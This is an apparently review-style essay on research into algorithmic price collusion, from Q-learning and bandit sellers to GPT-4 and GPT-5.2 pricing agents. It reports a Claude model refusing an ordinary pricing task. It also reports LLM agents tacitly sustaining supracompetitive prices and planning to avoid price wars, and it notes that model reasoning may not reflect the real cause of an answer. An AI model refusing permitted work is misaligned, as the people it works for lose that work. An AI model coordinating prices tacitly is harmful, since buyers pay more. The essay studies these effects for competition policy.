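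The argument works against a smooth system, but neighbouring entries in a lookup table can hold very different prices, so a small disturbance can lead to almost any price. Punishment would explain why prices fall so consistently. Random tables explain this less well, because on average they would send prices to the middle of the grid, around 1.70.

Early learning might also explain the apparent punishment. Sellers visit most situations mainly at the start of training, while their rivals are still picking prices largely at random, and den Boer and his coauthors calculate that the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. A seller that fell back on what it learned then would cut its price after any surprise, including a price rise or its own forced undercut. This is only a conjecture, but it fits a remark by Calvano and colleagues that the learned strategies, averaged across sessions,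 are almost flat and fairly competitive.

### Pairing strangers

If each seller had learned a strategy for colluding, some of its skill might carry over to a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-matching trained sellers, with exploration off but learning still on. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, which they took to mean that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. The profit gain then rose, and the new pairs settled somewhat below the original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. They regained the original level when the researchers turned exploration back on.

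Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off. In a similar market with 20 prices, pairs of sellers reached average profit gains of 70% to 87% during training. Sellers from separate training runs then played each other with their tables frozen, and on average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there. With learning switched on, these new pairs slowly recovered much of the profit gain.

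Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen version with their own sellers. Across 2,000 random matchings, the average price index was 0.134, compared with 0.669 for the original pairs. The drop was just as large when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Two sellers that have each learned to respond to 1.78 by charging 1.78 will keep charging it if they start there, but from most other starting points they no longer return to it.

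Eschenbaum and colleagues explain this as overfitting, meaning that each seller's strategy fits its training partner so closely that it performs worse with a new one. In their example, two pairs trained under identical conditions and settled on the same high price. One pair returned to that price from every situation, while the other could also settle at other prices, depending on where it started. A new pair made up of one seller from each never settled on the high price.

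That makes it unlikely that a firm could train a seller in a simulation and expect it to collude immediately with a seller it has not trained with. It is weaker evidence about whether the original pair was punishing departures from the high price. Many punishment strategies can support the same high price, and sellers that had learned different ones could easily keep triggering each other's punishments.

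Eschenbaum and colleagues did find one way to make high prices survive re-matching, by letting each seller remember only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these sellers still learned to earn profits well above the competitive level, and they kept earning them when paired with sellers they hadn't trained with. But a seller that can't remember its rival's price can't punish an undercut, so no reward-punishment scheme could have sustained the high prices that carried over best.

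### The departure that pays

The most direct test of deterrence is whether a seller could earn more by departing from its learned strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated this in two ways.

The first test was the original one, in which a seller undercuts for one period and then goes back to its table. On average, the seller gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 in later periods, and undercutting was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). The rival's response therefore works as a deterrent against this kind of undercutting.

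They then froze one seller's table and computed the best plan for the other seller, choosing the best price in every later period as well. Because the frozen table doesn't change, this is an ordinary planning problem with 225 situations and can be solved exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 93.7% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

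An undercut can lose money while a longer plan makes it, because a seller that returns to its old table takes part in the price war that follows. A planner can look for weak spots in the rival's table instead. Suppose a pair rests at 1.78, where each seller earns 0.323 per period, and the rival's table happens to contain this entry: after charging 1.93 against 1.66, charge 1.93 again. A seller that steers play into that situation can charge 1.66 and earn 0.412 in every period. If it takes three periods at 0.25 to get there, the plan is worth

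0.25 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.412 × 0.95³/0.05 ≈ 7.78

compared with 6.46 for staying at 1.78, a gain of about 20%.

This entry is invented, but entries like it probably account for some of the real gains. For a pair resting at 1.78, undercutting forever against a rival that never reacted would add only about 10%. The real gains average 17.5%, which suggests that many of the best plans do more than undercut, so a stronger optimiser wouldn't necessarily bring prices down to the competitive level.

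Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers never try the profitable departures. This slightly overstates the case, since random exploration does lead a seller to try them, but mostly while its rival is still behaving erratically. By the time the rival has settled down, exploration has nearly stopped, and the seller's estimates still reflect the rival's earlier behavior.

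They tested this explanation by adding prices to the grid without lengthening the training. More prices mean more situations to explore, and the average price index fell as expected, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. But the fall may have a simpler explanation. A table for 200 prices has eight million entries, so a seller can update at most a quarter of them in two million periods. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the best price against a random rival. If the sellers started with the same kind of table as in the original experiment, they already favoured that price before training and may have learned almost nothing on the fine grids.

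### Half the sessions or one pair in a thousand

Calvano and colleagues classed 50.5% of their sessions as Nash equilibria, while the audit found one equilibrium pair in 1,024. The difference matters because any pair in equilibrium at high prices must have a working deterrent. The right undercut from a high price always raises profit in that period, so only the rival's later response can make it unprofitable in the long run.

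Both teams held the rival's strategy fixed and tested whether the seller could have done better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original team's test was narrower than theirs. On their reading, Calvano and colleagues changed the seller's price in one period, assumed the seller followed its own table afterwards, and repeated this only for the situations that the pair's usual prices lead to. A seller can pass that test and still miss a profitable plan. If no single change raises profit in *any* of the 225 situations, then no series of changes does either, but testing only a few situations doesn't guarantee this.

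The original paper doesn't quite settle which reading is right. Calvano and colleagues write that they solved a system of linear equations, which fits the narrower reading, because finding a seller's best price in every later period isn't a linear problem. But they also describe the result as the best response to the rival's strategy, and conclude that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained seller. Their code is public, so another researcher could check.

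Their own numbers fit the narrower reading well. Across all 225 situations, they report an average loss of 1.8% from not choosing the best price. If that is the loss from one wrong choice, a planner who corrects the choice in every period can collect a similar gain again and again. With a discount factor of 0.95, repeated gains add up to

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20

times the gain from a single period. An average gain of about 0.9% per period would then be enough to produce 17.5% overall. If the 1.8% already covered the best possible plan, the two studies would simply contradict each other.

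Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods, whereas the original sellers learned without interruption until their behaviour was stable. When the auditors retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a very small sample, but 10.4% is still about 50 times the 0.2% average loss that Calvano and colleagues report for the situations their pairs visited.

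### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine when sellers keep prices high because cutting them would provoke retaliation, and spurious when sellers are merely missing a chance to earn more. They argue that which of the two occurs depends largely on how sellers explore.

They tested this with two sellers of identical products that cost 1 to make, in a market where buyers would pay up to 2. Sellers without memory couldn't retaliate. When these sellers explored by picking prices at random, they almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When they explored only because their tables started with unrealistically high values, they settled well above cost. With a one-period memory, sellers that explored in this second way still settled well above cost, even when they gave almost no weight to future profit. Those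 that explored at random charged high prices only when they were patient, and a forced undercut then set off the familiar price war.

The sellers with very high starting values, for which the team reported near-perfect collusion in 2020, may not have been genuinely colluding, since the same method produces high prices even where retaliation is impossible.

The main 2020 experiment used random exploration, so Calvano and colleagues count its high prices as genuine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso place them between genuine and spurious, because the rival's response does deter a single undercut but the sellers fail to find the best plan. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, den Boer and his coauthors accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but they see no reason yet for competition authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms not designed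 to collude.

The strongest evidence for genuine collusion is still that prices in the original experiment depended heavily on how patient the sellers were. The audit offers no rival explanation for this pattern, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran all their tests at a discount factor of 0.95. The most likely explanation is that patient sellers learn during training that a simple undercut tends to bring on low prices, and that this keeps them from undercutting even though a better planner could get around the response. Computing the best plan at several discount factors would test this, because the gap between what sellers earn and what they could earn should show whether patience improves their strategies or only raises their prices.

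## High prices from learners that make no threats

When Calvano and colleagues removed their sellers' memory, and with it any chance of punishment, prices fell close to the competitive level. But several research teams have used other learning rules to train memoryless sellers that charge far more than the competitive price. These sellers all wrongly estimate what they would earn at a different price.

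### Estimates that rise and fall together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a process they call spontaneous coupling. Their simplest market has two sellers with no costs, who can each charge 2 or 0.5. The total quantity sold is 3 minus the lower price, and buyers all go to the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Charging 0.5 therefore earns a seller more whatever its rival does.

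Each seller is a Q-learner with no memory, so its table has only one estimate for each price, and it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the sellers give no weight to future profit, and both start with estimates of 1.00 for the high price and 0.95 for the low one. In period 1, seller A tries the low price at random.

| Period | Price of A, B | Profit of A, B | A's new estimates (high, low) | B's new estimates (high, low) |
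|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 2 | 1.25, 0 | 1.000, 1.010 | 0.800, 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 | 1.000, 0.933 | 0.800, 0.885 |
| 3 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 1.25 | 0.800, 0.933 | 0.800, 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.800, 0.871 | 0.800, 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.800, 0.822 | 0.800, 0.838 |
| 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.625 | 0.800, 0.783 | 0.800, 0.795 |
| 7 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.840, 0.783 | 0.840, 0.795 |

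From period 4 to period 6 both sellers charge the low price, and the estimate for that price falls towards 0.625. The estimate for the high price stays at 0.800 because neither seller is charging it. That figure is badly out of date, since a seller charging 2 against a rival at 0.5 would earn nothing. But both sellers return to the high price at the same moment, so each earns 1, and the old estimate seems to have been about right. They then stay at the high price until random trials make the low one look attractive again.

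The return happens in exactly the same period partly because of the starting numbers. The cycles in Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations are less regular but keep recurring.

More exploration can break the cycle. If A had tried the high price at random in period 5, it would have earned nothing, and its estimate for that price would have fallen to 0.64. A second trial would have lowered the estimate to 0.512, below the 0.625 that the low price earns when both charge it, so A would have had no reason to return to the high price.

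How much exploration is enough? Banchio and Mantegazza work this out for a game in which two players each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays better individually, but both do better if both invest. If the players start with the same estimates, they are certain to end up keeping their money only when the share of random choices is at least

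1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At g = 1.8, this is two-thirds. Experiments usually use 10% or less, and at 10%, joint investment can survive whenever g is above about 1.1. The proof replaces the step-by-step updates with a smooth approximation, but simulations without the approximation behave similarly.

### Learning about prices nobody charged

The sellers in the table go back to the high price because they learn nothing about a price while they aren't charging it. Suppose each seller also calculated what the other price would have earned against its rival's actual price. In period 2, A would have found that the high price would have earned nothing. Each further period at the low price would have pushed A's estimate for the high price closer to zero, and the sellers would never have gone back to it.

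Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested both asynchronous updating, in which a seller corrects only its estimate for the price it charged, and synchronous updating, in which it corrects its estimates for all prices. Two sellers chose from 100 possible prices for identical products. Each product cost 2 to make, and buyers would pay up to 10. The sellers had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, which ruled out punishment.

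With synchronous updating, all 100 runs settled at 2.13, one of the two competitive prices on the grid, after about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, the median run settled at 8.34 and the lowest at 5.06.

These prices are high because of the sellers' initial profit estimates, which were all between 10 and 20. No price could earn that much, so each seller lowered its estimate for one price after another. A price sticks once both sellers happen to charge it and each earns more than it estimates for any other price. Each seller earns about 3.4 at a price of 8.89, where one of the runs settled, but about 0.06 at a price of 2.13. An estimate that starts at 15 and falls by a tenth with every failure needs about 14 failures to drop below 3.4, but about 52 to drop below 0.06. High prices therefore get many chances to stick before the competitive price gets any.

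This process is not specifically directed at high prices. Asker and colleagues prove that asynchronous sellers can settle on any price on the grid if their starting estimates vary enough. With logit demand, some runs ended below the competitive price and others above the monopoly price. Sellers coordinating to raise profits would have no reason to set prices in either range.

More sellers make an accidental match less likely. With asynchronous updating, prices ended above the competitive level in every run with two sellers, in 71.5% of runs with three, in about 20% with four and in 0.1% with ten. This share fell more slowly under logit demand, where 60.6% of runs with six sellers ended above the competitive level.

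Full synchronous updating requires a seller to know its rival's price and how buyers would respond to every alternative price. Asker and colleagues therefore tried telling the sellers only that demand falls as price rises. A seller that sold 50 units at a price of 6 can infer that it would have sold at least 50 at a price of 5 and at most 50 at a price of 7. It then corrects any estimate that conflicts with these limits. This lowered prices far more than random experiments did. The researchers point out that any shopkeeper reasons this way, and they expect sophisticated pricing software to do so too.

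They also tested sellers that remembered the last period's prices and valued future profit. With synchronous updating, these sellers' prices were no longer always competitive, but they were still well below those of asynchronous sellers. Calvano and colleagues' sellers updated asynchronously, so some of their high prices may come from the updating rule. That fits the audit of trained pairs, in which sellers missed profitable departures.

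### Price experiments that always match

Sellers can also draw the wrong conclusions when they test prices at the same time as each other. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers that ignore their rivals and test each price as if they were alone in the market. This assumption is plausible, as Hansen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 2.4% of the sellers of Amazon's best-selling products used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account.

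Their sellers used a standard rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". In period t it scores each price by

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the seller has charged it. The seller charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, so the rule explores without making random choices.

If A starts low and B starts high, again using Banchio and Mantegazza's two prices, each tries the other price in period 2. Both sellers now have the same record, a profit of 1.25 at the low price and 0 at the high one. Because they also follow the same rule, their prices always match from period 3 onwards. They charge the low price in periods 3 to 5, and each earns 0.625 per period. In period 6 the bonus leads both to try the high price, and each earns 1. Neither will ever again see what happens when only one of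 them charges the low price. Hansen and his coauthors prove that, when profits contain no random noise, the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

In their larger simulations, seller 1 sold

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

The competitive price was 0.4 and the monopoly price 0.8. If the two sellers' prices always move together, a seller that raises its price by 0.1 sees its sales fall by 0.03, but they would fall by 0.09 if it raised its price alone. Buyers therefore seem only a third as sensitive to that seller's price as they are. A seller that believed this would think its demand was 0.48 − 0.3 × price, and the best price for that demand is 0.8, the monopoly price.

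Noise keeps prices lower because it gives the two sellers different records. With the most noise, the median price after two million periods was 0.47, and the sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 3% of runs. With the least noise, the median was 0.75, and prices were that close in 69% of runs. Sellers that usually charged the price that looked best but picked one at random 1% of the time ended with prices near 0.41 at every noise level.

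That last result seems to conflict with coupling, which also happens among sellers that explore at random and rarely. The likely explanation is that Hansen's random explorers gave every past profit equal weight, while Banchio and Mantegazza's learners gave more weight to recent profits, so the latter's estimates could swing back and forth together indefinitely.

Sellers also need to use the same software for their experiments to match. Bichler and colleagues found in their 2026 simulations that prices quickly became competitive when UCB faced a different algorithm. Hansen and his coauthors looked for traces of the effect in Amazon data on 830 products. Where demand seemed steadiest, the top two sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. They don't claim that matched experiments caused this, because they couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms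 or costs.

### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about learners that traded electricity stored in batteries. The learners quickly arrived at decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin conclude that this could result from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated algorithms, and that a regulator could restore good outcomes by intervening while the algorithms learn.

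Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, used simulations to test whether firms would fix the problem themselves by choosing software that explores more. The owners of two memoryless Q-learning sellers chose how much their sellers explored. A seller that explores more discovers sooner that the low price is profitable, and can exploit a slower rival in the meantime. This led the owners to choose more exploration than was best for their joint profit, which weakened collusion but did not end it.

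Conjeaud also proves that in every equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than the competitive profit. An owner can always turn exploration off. If the rival explores, the seller that never explores settles on the competitive price and gains whenever the rival randomly charges more. If neither explores, both end up above the competitive profit. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the excess is, and even a tiny one would count as collusive under its definition.

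The result also depends on exploration continuing at a constant rate. Conjeaud cites two 2024 papers that find that, as exploration falls to zero, sellers exploring at random end up at the competitive outcome in the very long run. One of them also finds that some cooperation can survive if sellers explore less when the alternative looks worse, as Waltman and Kaymak's sellers did.

### Two kinds of regret

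All these sellers earn less profit than they could have. Computer scientists measure this shortfall as regret, and the theory of regret shows which learners can get stuck at high prices.

A seller's external regret is how much more total profit it would have made by charging the best single price in every period, with its rival's prices unchanged. A no-external-regret learner is one whose average regret per period shrinks to zero, whatever its rival does.

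Swap regret is a stricter test, applied separately to each price the seller used. For the periods in which the seller charged $4, for example, the test is whether some other price would have earned more. A no-swap-regret learner leaves no such improvement in the long run.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer per period, who will pay up to $4 and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices match, each seller gets half the sale. In this all-or-nothing market, competition should push prices down to a cent or two. If both sellers instead charge $4, then $2, then $1 for two periods, and keep repeating this cycle, each earns an average of $1 per period.

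No single price would have done better. Charging $3.99 every time wins one sale in four, $1.99 wins two in four, and $0.99 wins all four, so each earns just under $1 on average. The sellers therefore have no external regret, even though buyers pay $2 on average. But they have high swap regret, because in the periods when a seller charged $4 it earned $2, and $3.99 would have earned almost twice as much.

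No-swap-regret learning rules out high prices one at a time, starting from the top. When a seller charges the highest price in use, its rival charges the same or less. If the prices match, a slightly lower price would have won the seller the whole sale instead of half. If the rival's price is lower, a much lower price would have won the sale that the seller lost. A no-swap-regret learner therefore gives up the highest price. The same argument then applies to the next price down, and so on until almost no profit is left. According to *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), each seller's average profit falls to at most the margin from one step of the price grid. In a more general setting, *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also finds that no-swap-regret learners reliably avoid dominated choices, while learners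 that only avoid external regret may not.

High prices are possible with no-external-regret learners, but not necessarily likely. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that many common ones reach competitive prices in the all-or-nothing market when both sellers use them. These learners belong to the class that avoids prices with poor past records, for which Bichler and colleagues also proved convergence. The proof's bound on convergence time is extremely long (with 20 prices, it includes a factor of 20⁶⁰), but simulated learners usually converge far sooner.

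### A rival that never reacts

The main result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues is for the case where only one of two sellers is a learner. The other picks its price at random each period, with fixed odds. It ignores what the learner does, so it can't threaten the learner.

The model has two sellers with no costs and prices between 0 and 1. Buyers purchase the same total amount whatever the price, so the monopoly price is 1. In the main version, the cheaper seller gets every sale. The result also holds for logit demand if buyers are sensitive enough to price. Each seller can see the probabilities with which its rival chooses prices, and only long-run average profit counts.

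Suppose the fixed seller picks its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. Any no-external-regret learner will find this price. It then earns 0.25 per period and the fixed seller earns 0.125, so buyers pay 0.375 on average. By comparison, the competitive price is at most 0.02 when there are 100 possible prices.

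The fixed seller can do much better with other odds. Suppose its price is above p with a probability of about 0.37/p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns about 0.37 at every price in that range, because a higher price loses just enough sales to cancel the gain. A slightly higher probability on 0.99 makes 0.98 the learner's best choice. The learner wins about 37% of sales at that price, and the fixed seller wins the rest at lower prices, also earning about 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, nearly three-quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best odds for grids of up to 200 prices and got an average price above two-thirds. They prove that prices stay well above the competitive level however fine the grid is, as long as the second seller earns at least what it would with equal odds, but they haven't proved the two-thirds result for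 every grid.

If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by switching to another algorithm. The learner is already making its best response to the other seller's fixed odds, and an earlier theorem shows that no algorithm does noticeably better against such a learner than well-chosen fixed odds. This is a strong counterexample to the view that high prices come only from threats or from sellers failing to optimise.

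This still involves something like deterrence. While the learner charges 0.98, the fixed seller could win every sale at 0.97 and earn 0.97 per period instead of 0.37, but only until the learner moved down to 0.96. The fixed seller keeps its odds because undercutting would teach the learner to charge less. Although the learner would lower its price only because that had become its best choice, and not to punish, the fixed seller has much the same reason to hold back as it would under a threat.

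A law that banned threats would miss this arrangement. One seller's prices don't depend on its rival's, and the other seller runs a standard learning algorithm that leads to competitive prices when both sellers use it. Other researchers have proposed testing sellers for swap regret instead. Such a test would catch the first seller only if it covered both sellers. The first seller earns 0.37 when a price of 0.97 would have won every sale, given the learner's current price. The test would also penalise a firm for anticipating that its rival will follow a price cut, which is the difficulty Breyer saw in banning tacit collusion.

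### Whether to call it collusion

Under Harrington's definition, most of these sellers aren't colluding, because no reward-punishment scheme keeps their prices high. The OECD's description of tacit collusion, which Bichler and colleagues quote in their 2025 overview, involves competitors "recognizing their mutual interdependence", but the UCB sellers act as if they had no competitors. Their high prices also look fragile. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which more sophisticated algorithms exploit the ones that seem to collude.

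Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call coupling a form of collusion. They argue that an observer couldn't tell its outcomes from those of a market where sellers see each other's prices imperfectly and punish suspected undercutting. Buyers pay too much either way, and Abada and colleagues use the same reasoning to support their broader definition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also suggest widening the definition, but because their sellers charge high prices while optimising successfully.

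The stricter definition seems more useful for coupling, asynchronous updating and matched experiments, because it leads to the right remedy, which is to give those sellers better information about the prices they didn't charge. Even knowing that demand falls as price rises helps a great deal. Better information wouldn't help against the fixed seller, whose rival already knows its odds and makes the best response to them.

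## Language models told only to maximise long-run profit

Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, but a language model can start setting prices straight away. Its developer has trained it on an enormous amount of text and then to follow instructions, so a firm can describe the job in ordinary English and get a price back. Fish and colleagues asked whether these agents would also keep prices high. They released their first results in January 2024 and have added to them, most recently in August 2026.

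### What each agent sees

Two agents compete in the standard market for 300 periods. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so each agent gets a new prompt in every period. The prompt gives the cost per unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The researchers set this ceiling at random, between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price, to discourage absurdly high prices. The prompt also lists both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, and includes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that the agent wrote in the previous period. The agent writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets its next price.

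The prompt leaves out the demand formula, so the agent has to work out from its sales how buyers react to prices. It doesn't say whether the rival is a person or a program. The agents can't send each other messages, which agents in some other experiments have used to collude. The researchers also multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case a model treats a $2 product differently from a $20 one. (Prices below are on the original scale.)

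Fish and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't price well on its own is no use in a competitive market, so they first tested five models as monopolists. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 passed, reaching near-optimal prices within 100 periods in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 ended when it refused to do the task, in one case because its advice "could potentially manipulate prices". In further tests, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its two files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both files after every period.

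### Two prompts and two price levels

The main experiment compares two prompts that differ only in a few lines near the top.

| | Profit prompt (P1) | Undercutting prompt (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Maximise the user's long-run profit | The same |
| Exploration | Try many pricing strategies | Try many, "including possibly risky or aggressive options" |
| Reminder | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
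| Settling on a strategy | No instruction | Only when confident that it earns the most |

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, with GPT-4 pricing for both sellers, and averaged the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 (a price index of about 0.48) and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

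Some runs with the profit prompt even ended above the monopoly price, where both sellers would have earned more if both had charged less.

The undercutting prompt contains a fact about demand that the profit prompt lacks. Asker and colleagues had found that Q-learning sellers price much lower when given the information that demand falls as price rises. Fish and colleagues therefore asked agents with each prompt, before they had seen any sales, whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more. The agents answered yes in all 20 trials with each prompt. GPT-4 already had this information, so the undercutting prompt must have changed how the agents used it.

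The prompts differ in several ways, so it is harder to tell which words made the difference. The profit prompt warns against actions that hurt profit, and a price experiment often hurts profit at first. The undercutting prompt encourages risky experiments and discourages settling early. More exploration lowered prices among several of the simpler learners, so it may have done so here even without the line about undercutting. Fish and colleagues sorted the sentences in the agents' plans into 20 groups by meaning. Agents given the undercutting prompt wrote relatively more sentences about undercutting and exploring, while those given the profit prompt wrote relatively more about keeping prices where they were and reacting to the competitor.

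Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the prompts, the market and the number of runs. The profit prompt again led to higher prices and profits than the undercutting prompt. But only one of the 21 runs with the profit prompt ended above the monopoly price, and about a quarter ended at or below the competitive price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. The experiment therefore reproduced the gap between the prompts, but not the finding that both lead to supracompetitive prices.

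### Changing the market and the rival

Prices stayed above the competitive level in several variations on the GPT-4 experiment. In one, the value of buying nothing changed at random from period to period, and the prompt included a warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. These changes moved sales by only about 4% in either direction at a price of 1.80. In another, one seller had a better product. It charged more and earned more, but both sellers still priced above their competitive levels.

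Prices also stayed above the competitive level when one seller had the profit prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. The seller with the profit prompt charged less than it would have against a copy of itself. An owner who expects a competitor to use the profit prompt might therefore do better with the undercutting prompt. Larger differences between agents can lower prices further. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports this for a patient agent facing a short-sighted one. The format of agents' inputs and outputs also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents moved towards competitive prices when they received summarised histories and returned probabilities for a range of prices.

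Joseph Harrington suggested a test of patience, so Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Across 12 runs the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before. They take this as a sign that the high prices are robust. But the new wording doesn't specify how much less later profit is worth, and sustaining the monopoly price takes little patience in this market, so a slight preference for early profit shouldn't change prices much.

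The researchers also tried a first-price auction, in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays its own bid. Both bidders value the item equally, so competition should push each to bid its full value and leave no profit. Each of two prompts included a one-sentence reminder, one that lower bids mean lower payments and the other that higher bids win more often. With the reminder about payments, each bidder's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value, a little under a quarter of the 50% each would earn if both bid almost nothing. With the reminder about winning, it was only 0.6%.

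### A newer model

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt another 21 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79, and they describe prices and profits as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

The average profit gain was only about 0.43, but it would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had charged the average price of 1.79 in every run. Some runs must have had very unequal prices, or prices so high that they reduced both sellers' profits. The median profit gain was higher, at about 0.60. GPT-5.2 still prices well above the competitive level, but it profits less from doing so than GPT-4 did with the same prompt.

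Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same unevenness in eight shorter runs with GPT-5.2. Two runs reached cartel-like prices, and a third settled above the monopoly price. In another, the sellers charged very different prices. Two settled at low prices, and in the last two, prices were still falling when the run ended at period 100. The average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, too close to 1 to rule out chance.

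They also ran a much stronger test of patience by telling GPT-5.2 that future profit does not count. The average price index over six runs was 0.01, compared with 1.23 when it was told to maximise long-run profit. Calvano and colleagues got a similar result when they made their Q-learning sellers impatient. These results suggest that GPT-5.2 charges high prices because of what it expects to happen later, though samples of eight and six runs are small.

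### Price wars in the agents' notes

Language models write out their plans, so Fish and colleagues could search those plans for a motive. The GPT-4 agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Agents given the profit prompt wrote about 60% of those 239, although they wrote slightly fewer sentences overall.

An agent might mention a price war because it intends to start one. To check, the researchers used a standard tool that turns a sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared each of the 239 sentences with examples about avoiding a price war and examples about starting one, and 221 were closer to the examples about avoiding one.

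These sentences are rare, at about one in 370. Most of the agents' planning was about other things, such as which price range had been profitable so far. The prompt associated with higher prices also produced more talk of price wars, but the counts can't show that this talk influenced the prices.

### Implanting a sentence

To test for influence, Fish and colleagues changed what the agents had written. They call the method implantation, and it works as follows.

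1. Take a finished run and reset it to the moment before one of periods 2 to 13, with the price history intact.
2. Replace one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and erase its insights in case they contradict the sentence.
3. Let the agent choose its price, and compare it with the price it chose at that point in the original run.

One of the three sentences was "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", followed by a clause about profits. All three came from plans that GPT-4 had written with the profit prompt. The researchers tried each sentence on both agents, in all 42 runs and at all 12 periods, which gives 3,024 comparisons.

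On average the implanted sentence raised the next price by 0.039, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The rise was 0.058 in runs with the undercutting prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they didn't write this in their notes. The rise may also have been smaller for these agents because their prices were already higher and had less room to increase.

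When the researchers repeated the procedure with four sentences recommending undercutting, the next price fell by 0.038 on average. Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, but both tests erased them, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The two average changes differ by 0.077. Without a third test that implants a neutral sentence, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the warnings about price wars.

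The implanted text is a bigger problem because all three sentences advise the agent to avoid large price cuts or constant undercutting, and mention the price war only as the reason. An agent that followed the advice would charge more whether or not the reason influenced it. Implanting the same advice with a different reason, or with none, would separate the effect of the advice from that of the reason. The test also covers only one price near the start of a run, while the high prices to be explained came in periods 251 to 300. It does establish that the notes influence the prices, which was in doubt.

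### Whether the notes explain the prices

Other researchers have shown that a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually led to its answer. Fish and colleagues cite this as their reason for using implantation instead of taking the notes at face value. However, a sentence that changes the price when inserted did not necessarily produce the price in the original run, where most of the notes never mentioned a price war.

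One of their own examples shows that an agent's price can differ from what its notes recommend. In period 9 of a run with slightly different instructions, an agent wrote that the ideal price was 25 to 50 cents below its competitor's, which was last set at 1.85. In the same reply, the agent set its own price at 1.80, only 5 cents lower.

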